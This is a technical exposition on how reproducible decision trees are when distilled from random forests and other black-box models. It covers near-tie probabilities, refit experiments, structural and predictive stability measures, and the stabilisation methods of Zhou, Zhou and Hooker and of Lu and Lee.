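A *near tie* occurs when two candidate splits, or two candidate students, fit the teacher almost equally well. Suppose that one candidate's loss is lower by $\mu$ on average, and that the difference in loss varies from one input to the next with standard deviation $\sigma$. Over $n$ pseudo-data points, the average difference is then approximately normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The analyst picks the worse candidate whenever this average comes out with the wrong sign, which happens with probability

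$$P \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Two independent refits disagree if exactly one of them picks the worse candidate, so the probability of disagreement is $2P(1-P)$. The table gives both probabilities for $\mu = 0.002$ and $\sigma = 0.2$.

| Pseudo-data points | Standard deviation of the average difference | Probability of picking the worse candidate | Probability that two refits disagree |
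|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0063 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 0.0020 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 100,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0008 | 0.002 |

With 1,000 points, the choice is little better than a coin toss, which would make two refits disagree half the time. With 100,000, the problem almost disappears. But if the true gap were 0.0002, the probability of picking the worse candidate with 100,000 points would again be 0.38, and if the gap were zero, no amount of pseudo-data would settle the choice. Refits disagree even more often when more than two candidates tie. If ten were equally good, two refits would make the same choice only a tenth of the time.

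Near ties cost almost nothing in fidelity, since the worse candidate is by definition nearly as good as the better one.

### Features that stand in for each other

Correlated features are a common cause of near ties. In the breast-cancer data, the radius and perimeter of a cell nucleus are almost interchangeable, because the perimeter of a roughly round shape is about 6.3 times its radius. A cut-off on the radius and a matching cut-off on the perimeter therefore split the nuclei in almost the same way.

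When two splits treat more inputs alike, $\sigma$ shrinks, but $\mu$ shrinks faster, so the better split is harder to identify. If the splits give different losses on only a small share $q$ of inputs, $\mu$ is proportional to $q$, while $\sigma$ is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{q}$. The ratio $\mu/\sigma$, which determines the probability of a wrong choice, is therefore roughly proportional to $\sqrt{q}$. If the splits treat 99% of inputs alike instead of 96%, $q$ drops from 4% to 1%, the ratio halves, and the analyst needs four times as much pseudo-data to choose equally reliably.

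Refits on the breast-cancer data show this substitution. In Zhou, Xu and Hooker's most common tree, the root splits on the "worst radius", the most extreme radius among the nuclei in an image. In another of the more frequent trees, the root splits on the worst perimeter. A reader who saw only one of these trees could easily conclude that the forest relies on that measurement in particular.

The query distribution affects how close such ties are. Pseudo-data that preserve the correlation between radius and perimeter also preserve the near tie. Sampling each feature independently breaks the correlation, which may be why Zhou, Xu and Hooker got more reproducible three-level trees on these data with independent sampling than with kernel smoothing. Independent sampling had no such advantage for deeper trees.

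### How one changed split alters a whole tree

CART chooses each question using only the cases that reach it. If two candidate questions nearly tie at the bottom of a tree, a refit that picks the other one changes only that question. At the root, the same switch means that every later question is chosen using a different group of cases, and Zhou, Zhou and Hooker describe the consequences as cascading through the rest of the tree.

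Even without a cascade, small chances of change at each split add up. If each of the seven splits in a three-level tree independently has a 0.9 probability of staying the same in a refit, the whole tree stays the same with probability $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$. For the 31 splits of a five-level tree, the probability is about 0.04. It rises only to about 0.20 if each split has a 0.95 probability of staying the same.

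The splits in a real tree are not independent, but the calculation still holds if 0.9 is the probability that a split is reproduced given that all the earlier ones were. It gives only the probability of an exact match, not how much a refit differs from the original. A refit that changes one split at the bottom still shares the other six, but one with a new root may share hardly any. The breast-cancer tree with radius at its root and the one with perimeter at its root differ in six of their seven splits.

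The lower splits are also harder to reproduce if the analyst draws all the pseudo-data at the start. With 1,000 points and even splits, only about 60 points are left for choosing each split at the fifth level.

### What refit experiments have found

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker measured the variation on eight data sets. For each data set, they trained one forest of 200 trees and distilled it 100 times, each time into a tree with five levels of questions. Each refit used a new set of pseudo-data nine times as large as the training set. They considered this size reasonable for an analyst with no prior information, and it was larger than earlier work on distilling trees had used.

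| Data set | Features | Pseudo-data points per refit | Different trees in 100 refits | Refits that gave the commonest tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 88 | 4,500 | 100 | 1 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 3,150 | 99 | 2 |
| Climate-model failures | 18 | 3,600 | 100 | 1 |
| Cardiotocography | 30 | 10,134 | 100 | 1 |
| Red wine | 11 | 9,900 | 100 | 1 |
| White wine | 11 | 27,000 | 100 | 1 |
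| Abalone | 10 | 28,197 | 93 | 4 |
| Car | 6 | 9,000 | 70 | 7 |

On six of the eight data sets, practically every refit gave a new tree. This count is strict because it treats two trees as different even if they split on the same features at different cut-off values. Many readers would not care whether a tree splits at age 59 or 60. Zhou, Xu and Hooker ignore cut-offs and stop at three levels, so their trees repeat more often, but without stabilisation their most common breast-cancer tree still appeared in only 11% of refits.

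Measuring fidelity does not reveal how much students differ between refits. In Zhou, Zhou and Hooker's experiment, the distilled trees agreed with the forest on roughly 80% of cases or more, and trees from their stabilised method did no better or worse. In the journal version, accuracy and fidelity stayed the same when they varied the maximum amount of pseudo-data allowed per split, so they concluded that this maximum affects only reproducibility.

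Nearly all these results come from random forests. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker also tried one small neural network, with a single hidden layer of five units, on the breast-cancer data and found that its distilled trees were slightly more reproducible than the forest's. They think this is because the task is easy for a neural network, so it can give probabilities close to 0 or 1. The students still varied, and one small network on one data set is too little to show how neural networks compare with forests in general.

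Philipp, Rusch and colleagues (2017) show in *Measuring the Stability of Results from Supervised Statistical Learning* that stability depends on both the algorithm and the process that generates the data. An unstable algorithm such as tree growing can give stable results if the true relationship has the same form as the model. In distillation, the teacher supplies that relationship, so a forest that behaves much like a short series of yes/no questions should be easier to distill reproducibly into a tree than one whose predictions change gradually with many features.

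### Measuring differences in structure

The simplest measure of reproducibility is the share of refits that give the commonest structure. It is easy to understand, but it is only an estimate. If the share is near 50%, then 100 refits determine it with a standard error of about five percentage points. It also ignores how the remaining refits are distributed. Zhou, Xu and Hooker therefore also use the entropy of the shares,

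$$H = -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i ,$$

where $q_i$ is the share of refits with structure $i$. Entropy is 0 if every refit gives the same structure. If the refits divide evenly between two structures, it is 1 bit. If one structure accounts for half of them and 50 others for 1% each, it is 3.8 bits, although the commonest share is 50% in both cases. With 100 refits, entropy cannot exceed 6.6 bits. The refits for the depression questionnaire reached this ceiling, so the true entropy could be higher.

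Neither measure accounts for how much the structures differ. One way to compare two trees is by their feature overlap, which is the number of features that appear in both divided by the number that appear in at least one. The table gives this overlap for three pairs of trees from Zhou, Xu and Hooker's refits.

| Trees compared | Questions that differ, out of 7 | Overlap of features | Do the leaves hold the same cases? |
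|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography: irregular shape or circumscribed margin at the root | 5 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Mammography: same tree except that one question is about age 30–45 or age 45–60 | 1 | 0.71 | No |
| Breast cancer: worst radius or worst perimeter at the root | 6 | 1.00 | Only if the cut-offs happen to match |

The measures rank these pairs in opposite orders. The mammography trees with different roots have most of their questions in different places, but their overlap is perfect because they use the same six features. Like the earlier trees with A or B at the root, they are the same tree with its questions in a different order. Both split the patients by shape and margin into the same four groups, and each group gets the same final question in both trees, so the eight leaves hold the same patients. Zhou, Xu and Hooker count these as separate structures, so the most common mammography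 tree accounts for only 44% of refits without stabilisation. Counting the two together would give 62%.

An edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one tree into the other, has the same difficulty, since it treats logically equivalent trees as different. Bertsimas and Digalakis avoid this by describing a tree as a set of paths from root to leaf. A path's description gives the range of values it allows for each feature and the label at its leaf, but leaves out the order of the questions. The distance between paths $p$ and $q$ is

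$$d(p,q) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}} \frac{|u_j^p - u_j^q| + |l_j^p - l_j^q|}{2(u_j - l_j)} + \sum_{j \in \mathcal{C}} \frac{\lVert c_j^p - c_j^q \rVert_1}{c_j} + \lambda\, \mathbb{1}(k^p \neq k^q).$$

The first sum, over numerical features, compares the upper limits $u_j^p$ and $u_j^q$ and the lower limits $l_j^p$ and $l_j^q$ that the two paths place on feature $j$, and divides the differences by twice the feature's range, which runs from $l_j$ to $u_j$. If ages in the data run from 20 to 100, and one path allows ages up to 60 and the other up to 50, age contributes 10/160, or about 0.06. The second sum, over categorical features, divides the number of categories that only one path allows by the feature's total number of categories $c_j$. The last term adds a penalty $\lambda$ if the labels $k^p$ and $k^q$ differ. To compare whole trees, Bertsimas and Digalakis find the best matching between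 their paths.

By this measure, the distance between the two mammography trees with different roots is zero as long as their leaves have the same labels. Bertsimas and Digalakis consider this desirable because the trees test the same conditions. It is less desirable if readers take the root question to be the most important one, since they will then draw different conclusions from trees at distance zero. The distance also depends on how much of a feature's range a path covers, not on how many cases follow it. In the credit-card tree from the previous section, the root split off a wide range of payments that only 6 of 30,000 real clients had made. A change confined to that range could add a lot to the distance while affecting very few clients.

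The Rand index measures how similarly two trees group actual cases. It is the share of pairs of cases that both trees put in the same leaf or both put in different leaves. The index can be high by chance, because most pairs end up in different leaves whatever the tree. Two unrelated trees with eight equally large leaves would agree on about 78% of pairs, since $(1/8)^2 + (7/8)^2 = 0.78$. An adjusted version subtracts this baseline and rescales so that 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical groups. In this example, a raw index of 0.89 becomes about 0.5.

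Both versions of the index measure only how similarly the trees group the data, not whether they use the same splits or predict the same labels. If perimeter replaces radius throughout a tree, the groups barely change and the index stays close to 1, even though the printed explanation names a different feature. Two trees with the same groups but opposite predictions would score exactly 1.

### Same predictions, different explanations

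Bertsimas and Digalakis, like *Stable Update of Regression Trees* (2024), distinguish structural stability from semantic stability (similarity of predictions). Turney (*Bias and the Quantification of Stability*, 1995) saw the need for some kind of stability when he worked on decision trees for manufacturers. Process engineers used the trees to understand why a production line sometimes had a low yield. They had good reason to think the causes were fairly constant, so they were disturbed when new batches of data gave radically different trees. They lost confidence in the trees even when Turney and his colleagues could show the predictions were accurate.

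Turney nevertheless chose to measure stability by predictions. He objected that structural measures tend to be ad hoc, that they cannot compare a tree with a different kind of model, and that they count logically equivalent models as different. He defined the agreement of two models $f_1$ and $f_2$ as

$$\text{agree}(f_1, f_2) = P_{a \sim D}\big(f_1(a) = f_2(a)\big),$$

the probability that they give the same label to an input $a$ drawn from a distribution $D$. The stability of a procedure is the expected agreement between models fitted to two independent samples. Agreement is easy to estimate precisely. With 10,000 inputs, the standard error for a given pair of models is at most half a percentage point.

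The result depends heavily on $D$. Turney preferred to draw inputs uniformly from all possible combinations of features, because two different rules can agree on all the real data. He illustrated this with a philosopher who defined a person as a featherless biped, until a pupil brought him a plucked chicken. The definition had worked for everything the philosopher had met, but it didn't mean the same thing as "person".

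Correlated features can hide differences between trees in the same way. Suppose two yes/no features have the same value in 95% of real cases. One tree predicts "malignant" whenever the first feature is present, and another whenever the second is. The trees agree on 95% of real cases but on only 50% of uniformly drawn inputs. A hospital that wants to know how many patients would get a different prediction needs the figure for real cases. An auditor who wants to know whether two trees express the same rule will learn more from the uniform inputs, even though some of them could never occur.

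Comparing predictions, even on uniform inputs, would miss some of the differences that bothered the engineers. The two mammography trees with different roots agree on every possible input if their leaves have the same labels, so they would be perfectly stable by Turney's measure. An engineer comparing the printed trees would still see a new question at the top. An analyst who uses a tree to explain the forest therefore has to check its structure as well as its predictions.

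High fidelity guarantees some stability in predictions. If two students each match the teacher on 95% of cases, they must match each other on at least 90%, because at least one of them differs from the teacher on at most 10% of cases. At 80% fidelity, which is closer to what Zhou, Zhou and Hooker found, the guarantee falls to 60%. Two of their trees could therefore match the same forest equally well and still disagree with each other on up to 40% of cases.

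## How much pseudo-data makes a tree's splits reproducible?

The amount depends on how close the best candidate splits are, which an analyst seldom knows in advance. The earlier calculation, in which the choice between two candidates was nearly random with 1,000 points and almost settled with 100,000, assumed that the true gap between them was known. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker drop that assumption in their method for growing a student, the approximation tree. At each split, the analyst estimates the gap from the pseudo-data drawn so far, calculates the chance that a fresh sample would produce a different split, and keeps drawing until that chance is small.

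### The gap between two splits

Suppose split 1 is ahead of split 2 on the current pseudo-data. Let $\hat g_1$ and $\hat g_2$ be the average Gini index of the two groups that each split produces, so that lower is better, and let $\hat D = \hat g_2 - \hat g_1$ be the lead. This is also the difference between the two Gini gains, because the root's index cancels. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker show that with $n$ points of pseudo-data, approximately,

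$$\hat D \sim N\!\left(\Delta,\; \frac{\tau^2}{n}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the true gap, which unlimited pseudo-data would reveal, and $\tau^2$ measures how much the comparison varies from one point to the next. This is a central limit theorem, like the one that makes the average of many measurements follow a bell curve. The Gini index squares the class shares, so it is not itself a simple average. They deal with this by the delta method, which replaces a smooth function of averages with a straight-line approximation.

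With two classes there is a shorter way to see the result. Apart from a term that is the same for every split, the Gini index after a split is twice the average squared difference between the teacher's probability for a point and the mean probability in that point's group. The lead $\hat D$ is therefore the average, over all the points, of

$$d_i = 2\big[(y_i - m_2(x_i))^2 - (y_i - m_1(x_i))^2\big],$$

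where $y_i$ is the teacher's probability of malignancy, and $m_1(x_i)$ and $m_2(x_i)$ are the mean probabilities in the groups to which splits 1 and 2 send the point. For large samples, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of $d_i$.

In the invented case with features A and B, the split on A led by an average of 0.04 per point. A point with both features contributes 0.035 to that average, a point with only A contributes 0.08, a point with only B contributes 0, and a point with neither contributes 0.045. The standard deviation of these four values is 0.0285, so with 100 points the standard error of the lead is about 0.003. The lead is 14 times its standard error, so practically every refit would split on A.

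### Would a second draw choose the same split?

Now imagine a second, independent draw of $n$ points, in which split 1 leads by $\hat D^*$. The refit goes wrong if $\hat D^*$ is negative. Each lead has variance $\tau^2/n$ around the same true gap, so their difference has twice that variance, and the estimated chance of a reversal is

$$p = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\hat D}{\sqrt{2}\,\hat\tau}\right).$$

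The variance doubles because both draws have random error, and the first may have exaggerated the lead. An ordinary one-sided test at the 10% level allows only for the error in the first draw, and accepts a lead of 1.28 standard errors. With a lead of that size, the formula above gives an 18% chance that the second draw reverses the order.

This reasoning is incomplete because the second draw does not depend on the first, so $\hat D^*$ centres on the true gap $\Delta$, not the observed lead $\hat D$. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker treat the calculation as a prediction interval. A Bayesian argument gives the same formula if we assume a flat prior, meaning that every value of the true gap was equally plausible beforehand. After the first draw, the true gap then has a normal distribution with mean $\hat D$ and variance $\tau^2/n$, and the second draw's error adds another $\tau^2/n$.

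The flat prior makes $p$ too low for near ties, because the leader is often ahead by luck. If two splits are truly tied, a second draw reverses their order half the time, but in about 7% of first draws one leads by enough to bring $p$ below 0.10.

To accept split 1 with a tolerance of $\alpha$, the analyst needs $p < \alpha$, which means

$$\hat g_1 - \hat g_2 < -Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\tau^2}{n}},$$

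where $Z_\alpha$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$ (1.28 for $\alpha = 0.10$). The 2018 paper prints this inequality without the minus sign. Taken literally, that version would accept every leader, however small its lead, because $\hat g_1 - \hat g_2$ is negative for any split that is ahead. Zhou, Xu and Hooker give the matching condition for whole students with the correct sign.

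### How many more points to draw

If $p$ is too large, the analyst can estimate the sample size that would bring it down to $\alpha$. The ratio of $\hat D$ to $\hat\tau$ estimates a fixed property of the two splits, so only the factor $\sqrt{n}$ will change systematically as the sample grows. Setting the new value equal to $Z_\alpha$ gives

$$n' = n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2 .$$

With 1,000 points, $p = 0.30$ and $\alpha = 0.10$, the two values are 1.282 and 0.524. Their ratio is 2.44 and its square is 5.97, so the analyst needs about 6,000 points. The required number rises steeply as the first result approaches a tie.

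| Estimated chance of a reversal with 1,000 points | Points needed to reduce it to 0.10 |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2,300 |
| 0.30 | 6,000 |
| 0.40 | 26,000 |
| 0.45 | 104,000 |
| 0.49 | 2,600,000 |

These figures assume that the lead stays the same size relative to $\hat\tau$. In practice this ratio changes, and a competing split may even take the lead, so the analyst recalculates after each addition of pseudo-data and usually needs several rounds.

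A near tie can require millions of points, so Zhou, Zhou and Hooker cap the pseudo-data for each split. On reaching the cap, the analyst takes the leading split even though it has not passed the test. A finished tree can therefore contain some splits that met the tolerance and others that were only ahead when the cap was reached. A reader cannot tell them apart unless the analyst marks them.

### Many rivals at once

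At most nodes, the leader has many rivals. The analyst computes a reversal probability for each rival and adds them up. By Bonferroni's inequality, the sum is at least as large as the chance that at least one rival overtakes the leader in a second draw. For three rivals, probabilities of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02 add up to 0.09, which is within a tolerance of 0.10, but for ten rivals, probabilities of 0.02 each add up to 0.20.

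The sum often exaggerates the risk because competing splits tend to beat the leader in the same draws. If a split at age 59 beats the leader in a second draw, a split at age 60 probably does too, but the sum counts them separately. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker suggest using the sum in place of $p$ in the formula for $n'$, but the formula gives an infinite number of points when the sum is 0.5 and a meaningless answer when it is higher. They also mention a simpler option, testing only the two best splits against each other.

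Zhou, Zhou and Hooker limit the number of competing splits in two ways. They consider only splits that a tree grown on the original training cases could have used, with cut-offs halfway between neighbouring values among the training cases that reach the node. They also discard splits that are clearly worse than the best one after a round or two, using Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure for multiple tests, and add up the probabilities only for the rest. Discarding splits saves a great deal of computation, but the sum then omits the small chance that each discarded split would be chosen in a second draw.

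Zhou, Zhou and Hooker describe their control of $\alpha$ as relatively conservative, citing both the adding up and the repeated testing. The first reason is sound, but repeated testing normally makes the control less conservative, because each new round gives a split that leads by chance another opportunity to pass.

The tolerance also applies to each split separately. To keep the chance of any change in a tree with 31 splits to 10%, the same inequality would require a tolerance of about 0.003 at each split. That would raise $Z_\alpha$ from 1.28 to 2.72, so each split would need about four and a half times as much pseudo-data.

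### Growing the tree

The algorithm is CART with this test added. At each node, the analyst generates fresh pseudo-data by adding noise to the training cases that reached the node and keeping only the results that satisfy every condition on the path from the root. In the experiments on real data, the variance of the noise was about one-fiftieth of each feature's range, and a categorical value moved to a neighbouring category with probability 1/7. The lower splits therefore get as much pseudo-data as they need, but these data are generated from fewer real cases at each level, so deep splits depend on the teacher's behaviour near a handful of people.

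### What the refits showed

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker first tried the method on an artificial problem that should have been easy. It had five features, each uniform between 0 and 1. The true probability was almost a decision tree itself, with one threshold on the first feature, further thresholds on the second and fifth, and two curved boundaries involving the third and fourth. They trained a forest of 100 trees on 1,000 cases, held it fixed, and distilled it 100 times into five-level trees with $\alpha = 0.10$. They did this with caps of 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 points per node.

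All 100 refits had the same structure only at the highest cap, which implies that some nodes needed close to a million points. The trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of new cases at every cap, so an analyst who used fidelity to choose the amount of pseudo-data would have stopped at 10,000 points without seeing that the structure was still changing.

On the eight real data sets from the earlier refit experiment, they capped the number of points per split at 500,000 and used the same tolerance. The last column of the table repeats the earlier result for trees grown from a single fixed draw.

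| Data set | Different approximation trees in 100 refits | Refits that gave the commonest one | Commonest tree with a single draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 6 | 86 | 1 |
| Climate-model failures | 4 | 86 | 1 |
| Breast cancer | 6 | 69 | 2 |
| Cardiotocography | 9 | 68 | 1 |
| White wine | 25 | 30 | 1 |
| Abalone | 14 | 26 | 4 |
| Red wine | 26 | 18 | 1 |
| Car | 41 | 13 | 7 |

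These are large improvements, particularly since trees with different cut-offs still count as different. But on four of the data sets, the most common tree appeared in fewer than half of the refits. The number of features does not explain which data sets are difficult, since the car data have only 6 and did worst, while the questionnaire has 88 and did as well as any. In white wine, the two most common trees appeared 30 and 28 times, as one would expect if a single near tie remained unresolved at the cap. The breast-cancer result also looks less secure than the table suggests, because Zhou, Xu and Hooker later found approximation trees unstable on data of that kind.

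The comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from the test. A tree grown from a single draw had at most about 28,000 points for all its splits, while an approximation tree could use up to 500,000 for each split. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker expect that a single draw would do about as well if it were large enough to give every node as many points as in an approximation tree. The benefit of the test would then be that it uses fewer points overall, because it draws many only for close decisions. They did not run the simplest alternative, a fixed 500,000 points at every node.

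On the questionnaire data, 86 refits produced the same tree, the screening tool described earlier, which asks each person at most five questions. It has 14 splits, on 12 of the 88 questions. The next two most common trees appeared 5 and 4 times. Although only 836 people had filled in the questionnaire, some splits used the full 500,000 pseudo-data points. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker suspect that there were so many possible questions and cut-offs that the best ones were indistinguishable. They suggest that an analyst could draw up a short list of acceptable splits beforehand. A psychiatrist who considers two questions interchangeable could then remove one, and no computing would be needed to choose between them.

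The tree distilled from the reoffending forest, which was trained on 7,214 defendants from Broward County, nearly always splits on age or the number of previous offences. It splits on race once, at the fourth level, among 918 defendants who were 33 or younger and had more than four previous offences. An auditor would want to know how often that split reappears when the tree is refitted, but Zhou, Zhou and Hooker don't report this.

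### When should a tree stop growing?

A reproducible split can still reflect noise in the forest's training data. If the forest predicts slightly higher risks for one group only because of a few unusual training records, enough pseudo-data will identify that difference every time. The test for choosing a split can't detect this problem because it accounts only for the random draw of pseudo-data. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker therefore add a second test, which estimates whether the forest's predictions within a node differ by more than the forest's own uncertainty.

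It relies on results about random forests in which each tree trains on a random subset of the records. If there are $N$ records, $k$ per tree and $m$ trees, the forest's prediction for a given case is approximately normal with variance

$$\frac{k^2}{N}\,\zeta_1 + \frac{1}{m}\,\zeta_k .$$

Here $\zeta_1$ is the covariance between the predictions of two trees that share one training record, and $\zeta_k$ is roughly the variance among individual trees. Adding trees shrinks the second term but not the first, which reflects the limited training data. The analyst can estimate $\zeta_1$ without training more forests by checking how strongly each tree's prediction depends on whether its subset contained a given record.

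To test a node, the analyst generates $s$ points inside it and obtains the forest's predictions $\hat F$ and their estimated covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$. If the forest is really constant within the node, the predictions should differ from their mean only as much as $\hat\Sigma$ allows. The test statistic is

$$T = (C\hat F)^{\top}\,(C\hat\Sigma C)^{+}\,(C\hat F), \qquad C = I - \tfrac{1}{s}J,$$

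where $I$ is the identity matrix, $J$ is a matrix of ones, and multiplying by $C$ subtracts the mean. A large $T$ means that there is still something to split.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker write an ordinary inverse where the formula above has a generalised one (the plus sign), and compare $T$ with a chi-square distribution with $s$ degrees of freedom. But subtracting the mean makes the $s$ values add up to zero, so the matrix has rank $s-1$ and no ordinary inverse. The correct reference distribution has $s-1$ degrees of freedom. The error makes the test slightly too conservative about splitting. With $s = 10$, as they chose, a nominal 5% test would wrongly find a difference about 3% of the time. They also average the p-values from ten sets of ten points, which makes the test more conservative still.

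Zhou, Zhou and Hooker tested the method in a simulation where a single split captures all of the signal. The outcome was −1 when the first of two features was below 0.5 and +1 otherwise, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. They generated 500 data sets of 1,000 cases and trained a forest of 10,000 trees on each. At the 0.05 threshold, the test supported a split at the root in all but 3 of the 500 data sets, a power of 0.994, and never supported another split below it. The forests were unusually large to keep the variance estimates steady, whereas those in the refit experiments had 200 trees.

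On real data the rule rarely stops a split, because the trees reach their size limit first. In the depression tree, the p-value is about $10^{-158}$ at the root and about $10^{-5}$ at the least significant node. The forest's predictions still vary in every group that the tree splits, and Zhou, Zhou and Hooker conclude from this and the reoffending tree that going beyond five levels would continue to uncover real signal. Under the rule, only one node in the reoffending tree should not have been split. It covers 2,006 defendants, and its p-value of 0.06 is above the 0.05 threshold. The node that splits on race has a p-value of 0.015. That is evidence that the forest's predictions vary within the group, but not that they vary by race, since the test does not involve the feature chosen for the split.

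The stopping rule requires a teacher whose predictions have a known sampling distribution, and Zhou, Zhou and Hooker know of few such teachers other than forests. The test for choosing splits doesn't require this. When they applied it to a small neural network trained on breast-cancer data, raising the cap from 5,000 to 50,000 points again reduced the number of different trees. Even together, the two tests don't guarantee that a forest trained on other records would lead to the same explanation, a question Zhou, Zhou and Hooker leave for future work.

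### Repeating each split instead of testing it

Lu and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, measure the stability of a split directly. At each node, the analyst draws a fresh set of pseudo-data and finds the best single split, repeating this about 100 times. First-level stability is the share of repeats that split on each feature. Second-level stability is the spread of the cut-offs among repeats that split on the same feature. If 97 repeats split on age, with cut-offs between 59 and 61, the analyst can rely on the feature and knows roughly how precise the cut-off is. The analyst then splits the node on the most common feature, using its most frequent cut-off, and moves on to the next node.

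This amounts to a vote, which can be much more reliable than a single draw. If one draw picks the better of two features 60% of the time, a majority of 100 draws picks it about 97% of the time. Pooling the 100 draws into one sample would do even better, because a vote ignores how far ahead the winner was in each draw. Under the normal approximation used above, the pooled sample would pick the better feature more than 99% of the time. Repeating the draws, however, lets the analyst see the actual variation without needing a formula for it. Neither approach helps much when the two features are nearly tied. If a single draw is right 51% of the time, the vote is right only slightly more often.

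Every level of the tree also needs enough pseudo-data, because a small shift in a cut-off near the root can change the splits below it. Lu and Lee draw new pseudo-data inside each node's region and reduce the amount by only 10% per level. Starting from 60,000 points, a node at the fourth level would get about 44,000, compared with 7,500 in an ordinary tree that divided a single sample evenly. The analyst can instead give more points to the nodes where more of the teacher's variation remains unexplained.

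Repeating every split 100 times would be too slow for a large tree, so Lu and Lee do it only for the few splits near the top that people will read. Below those, they grow large ordinary trees to keep the predictions close to the teacher's. They choose the number of readable splits using an "explanation index", which is each split's share of the whole tree's total reduction in impurity or squared error. For example, the analyst might add readable splits until they account for 70% of that reduction. The large trees underneath can still change from one refit to the next, and every prediction depends partly on them.

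### Does the best cut-off settle down?

Lu and Lee criticise the earlier work on approximation trees for covering only one splitting criterion and for not establishing when a split converges. Their own theorems cover squared error and a family of impurity measures that includes the Gini index, for both numerical and categorical features. They assume a greedy search, pseudo-data drawn uniformly over each feature's range, and a single best split. Under these conditions, they argue, the fitted cut-off approaches the best one with an error proportional to $1/n$. For a feature that runs from $a$ to $b$, they give an approximate 95% interval of

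$$\hat x \pm \frac{3(b-a)}{2(n-1)} .$$

With ages from 20 to 100 and 1,000 points, the margin is 0.12 years.

The interval is based on the probability that at least one pseudo-data point falls very close to the best cut-off. This is the right calculation if the teacher's prediction jumps there. The example used to check it was a step function, and the interval had the correct coverage with about 500 points or more. The interval is too narrow if the teacher's predictions change gradually. Suppose the prediction rises steadily from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1. The best cut-off under squared error is 0.5, but neighbouring values are almost as good. With 1,000 uniform points, the fitted cut-off has a standard deviation of about 0.009, so 95% of refits fall within 0.018 of the best value. The formula gives a margin of 0.0015, a twelfth of that, and its margin shrinks with $1/n$, while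 the true margin shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The theorems also deal with one feature at a time. They cover where to cut on age, for instance, but give no rate for the more important choice between age and another feature. The assumption of a single best split excludes exact ties, though not near ones. When several splits tie exactly, the fitted split keeps moving among them however large the sample. Lu and Lee call this oscillation in *Distillation Decision Tree* (2022), an earlier version of the work, and an analyst can detect it by looking at the distribution of splits over many repeats. In the journal version they say that exact ties hardly ever occur, and that when they do, either split is a reasonable choice. That is true if the tree only has to predict, but people who read it to learn what the teacher relies on should at least be told about the other splits.

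### Results of the repeated splits

Lu and Lee's main simulation uses an irregular function of two features. They trained a random forest on 50 observations from it and distilled the forest into a tree with nine readable splits. Eight of the splits used the same feature in every repeat, and the ninth used the same feature in 97% of repeats. They also compared distilled trees with ordinary trees fitted directly to the 50 observations, measuring both against a tree fitted to all 2,601 points of the function. Over 100 simulations, the average squared error was 12.2 for the distilled trees and 22.4 for the ordinary ones.

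The stability figures are for single splits, with all the splits above them held fixed. They are not comparable with the 86 out of 100 for the depression questionnaire, which is how often the whole procedure reproduced the same tree. Lu and Lee did not compare their method with approximation trees.

They also applied it to house prices in 506 districts of Boston. In five-fold cross-validation, the squared error was 10.9 for the random forest, 14.9 for the tree distilled from it, 23.2 for a linear regression and 24.9 for an ordinary tree. The readable splits, which began with whether houses had about seven rooms or more, accounted for 74.5% of the explanation index. When the teacher was a support vector machine, another black-box model, they accounted for only 26.3%, so the readable part of that tree explains little of its teacher's behavior.

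Uniform sampling produced branches that covered few or no real districts. Two branches of the support vector machine's tree contained none, and Lu and Lee removed them. A branch of the forest's tree suggested that large houses in poorer districts cost less than small ones in richer districts, but only 1.2% of the districts, about six, fell into it. Lu and Lee recommend printing the share of real cases at every node, because a split can be perfectly stable and important to the teacher's predictions across the whole range of possible inputs, yet apply to very few real cases.

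In data on 481 heart-attack patients, the distilled tree predicted survival as well as its teacher, a random forest adapted for survival times. Both had a concordance index of 0.797, meaning they ranked about 80% of comparable pairs of patients correctly. A standard regression model scored 0.766. The tree's first split, on whether the patient had gone into cardiogenic shock, accounted for 84% of the explanation index. The next split, at age 67, accounted for 4%. Clinicians already know that shock is dangerous, so Lu and Lee expect researchers to be more interested in the age split.

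With up to 60,000 points per draw, a readable split took less than a minute to fit. Lu and Lee consider that many points enough for teachers with fewer than about 20 continuous features. With more features, uniformly sampled points become too sparse to cover the space, and they suggest concentrating the sampling where the teacher's predictions are most informative, or first reducing the number of dimensions.

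## Can one method stabilise any kind of student?

Approximation trees and Lu and Lee's repeated splits both depend on growing a tree one question at a time, which lets the analyst check each question before moving on. For falling rule lists and formulas, the computer instead searches for the whole student at once. Zhou, Xu and Hooker therefore designed a method that compares finished students. It works for any kind of student, provided the analyst can generate many candidates, calculate each one's loss against the teacher, and decide when two have the same structure.

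### The procedure

The analyst chooses a size limit, a tolerance $\alpha$, a starting amount of pseudo-data $n$ and a maximum amount, then follows these steps:

1. Generate a pool of candidate students within the size limit and group them by structure.
2. Draw a new sample of $n$ pseudo-data points and calculate each candidate's average loss on it. Keep only the candidate with the lowest loss in each group.
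3. Call the best of these the leader. For each rival, estimate the probability that it would beat the leader on another sample of $n$ points, and add up these probabilities.
4. If the sum is below $\alpha$, stop and return the leader. Otherwise, work out how much pseudo-data would bring the sum below $\alpha$, and go back to step 1 with that amount.
5. On reaching the maximum, return the leader even though it has not passed the test.

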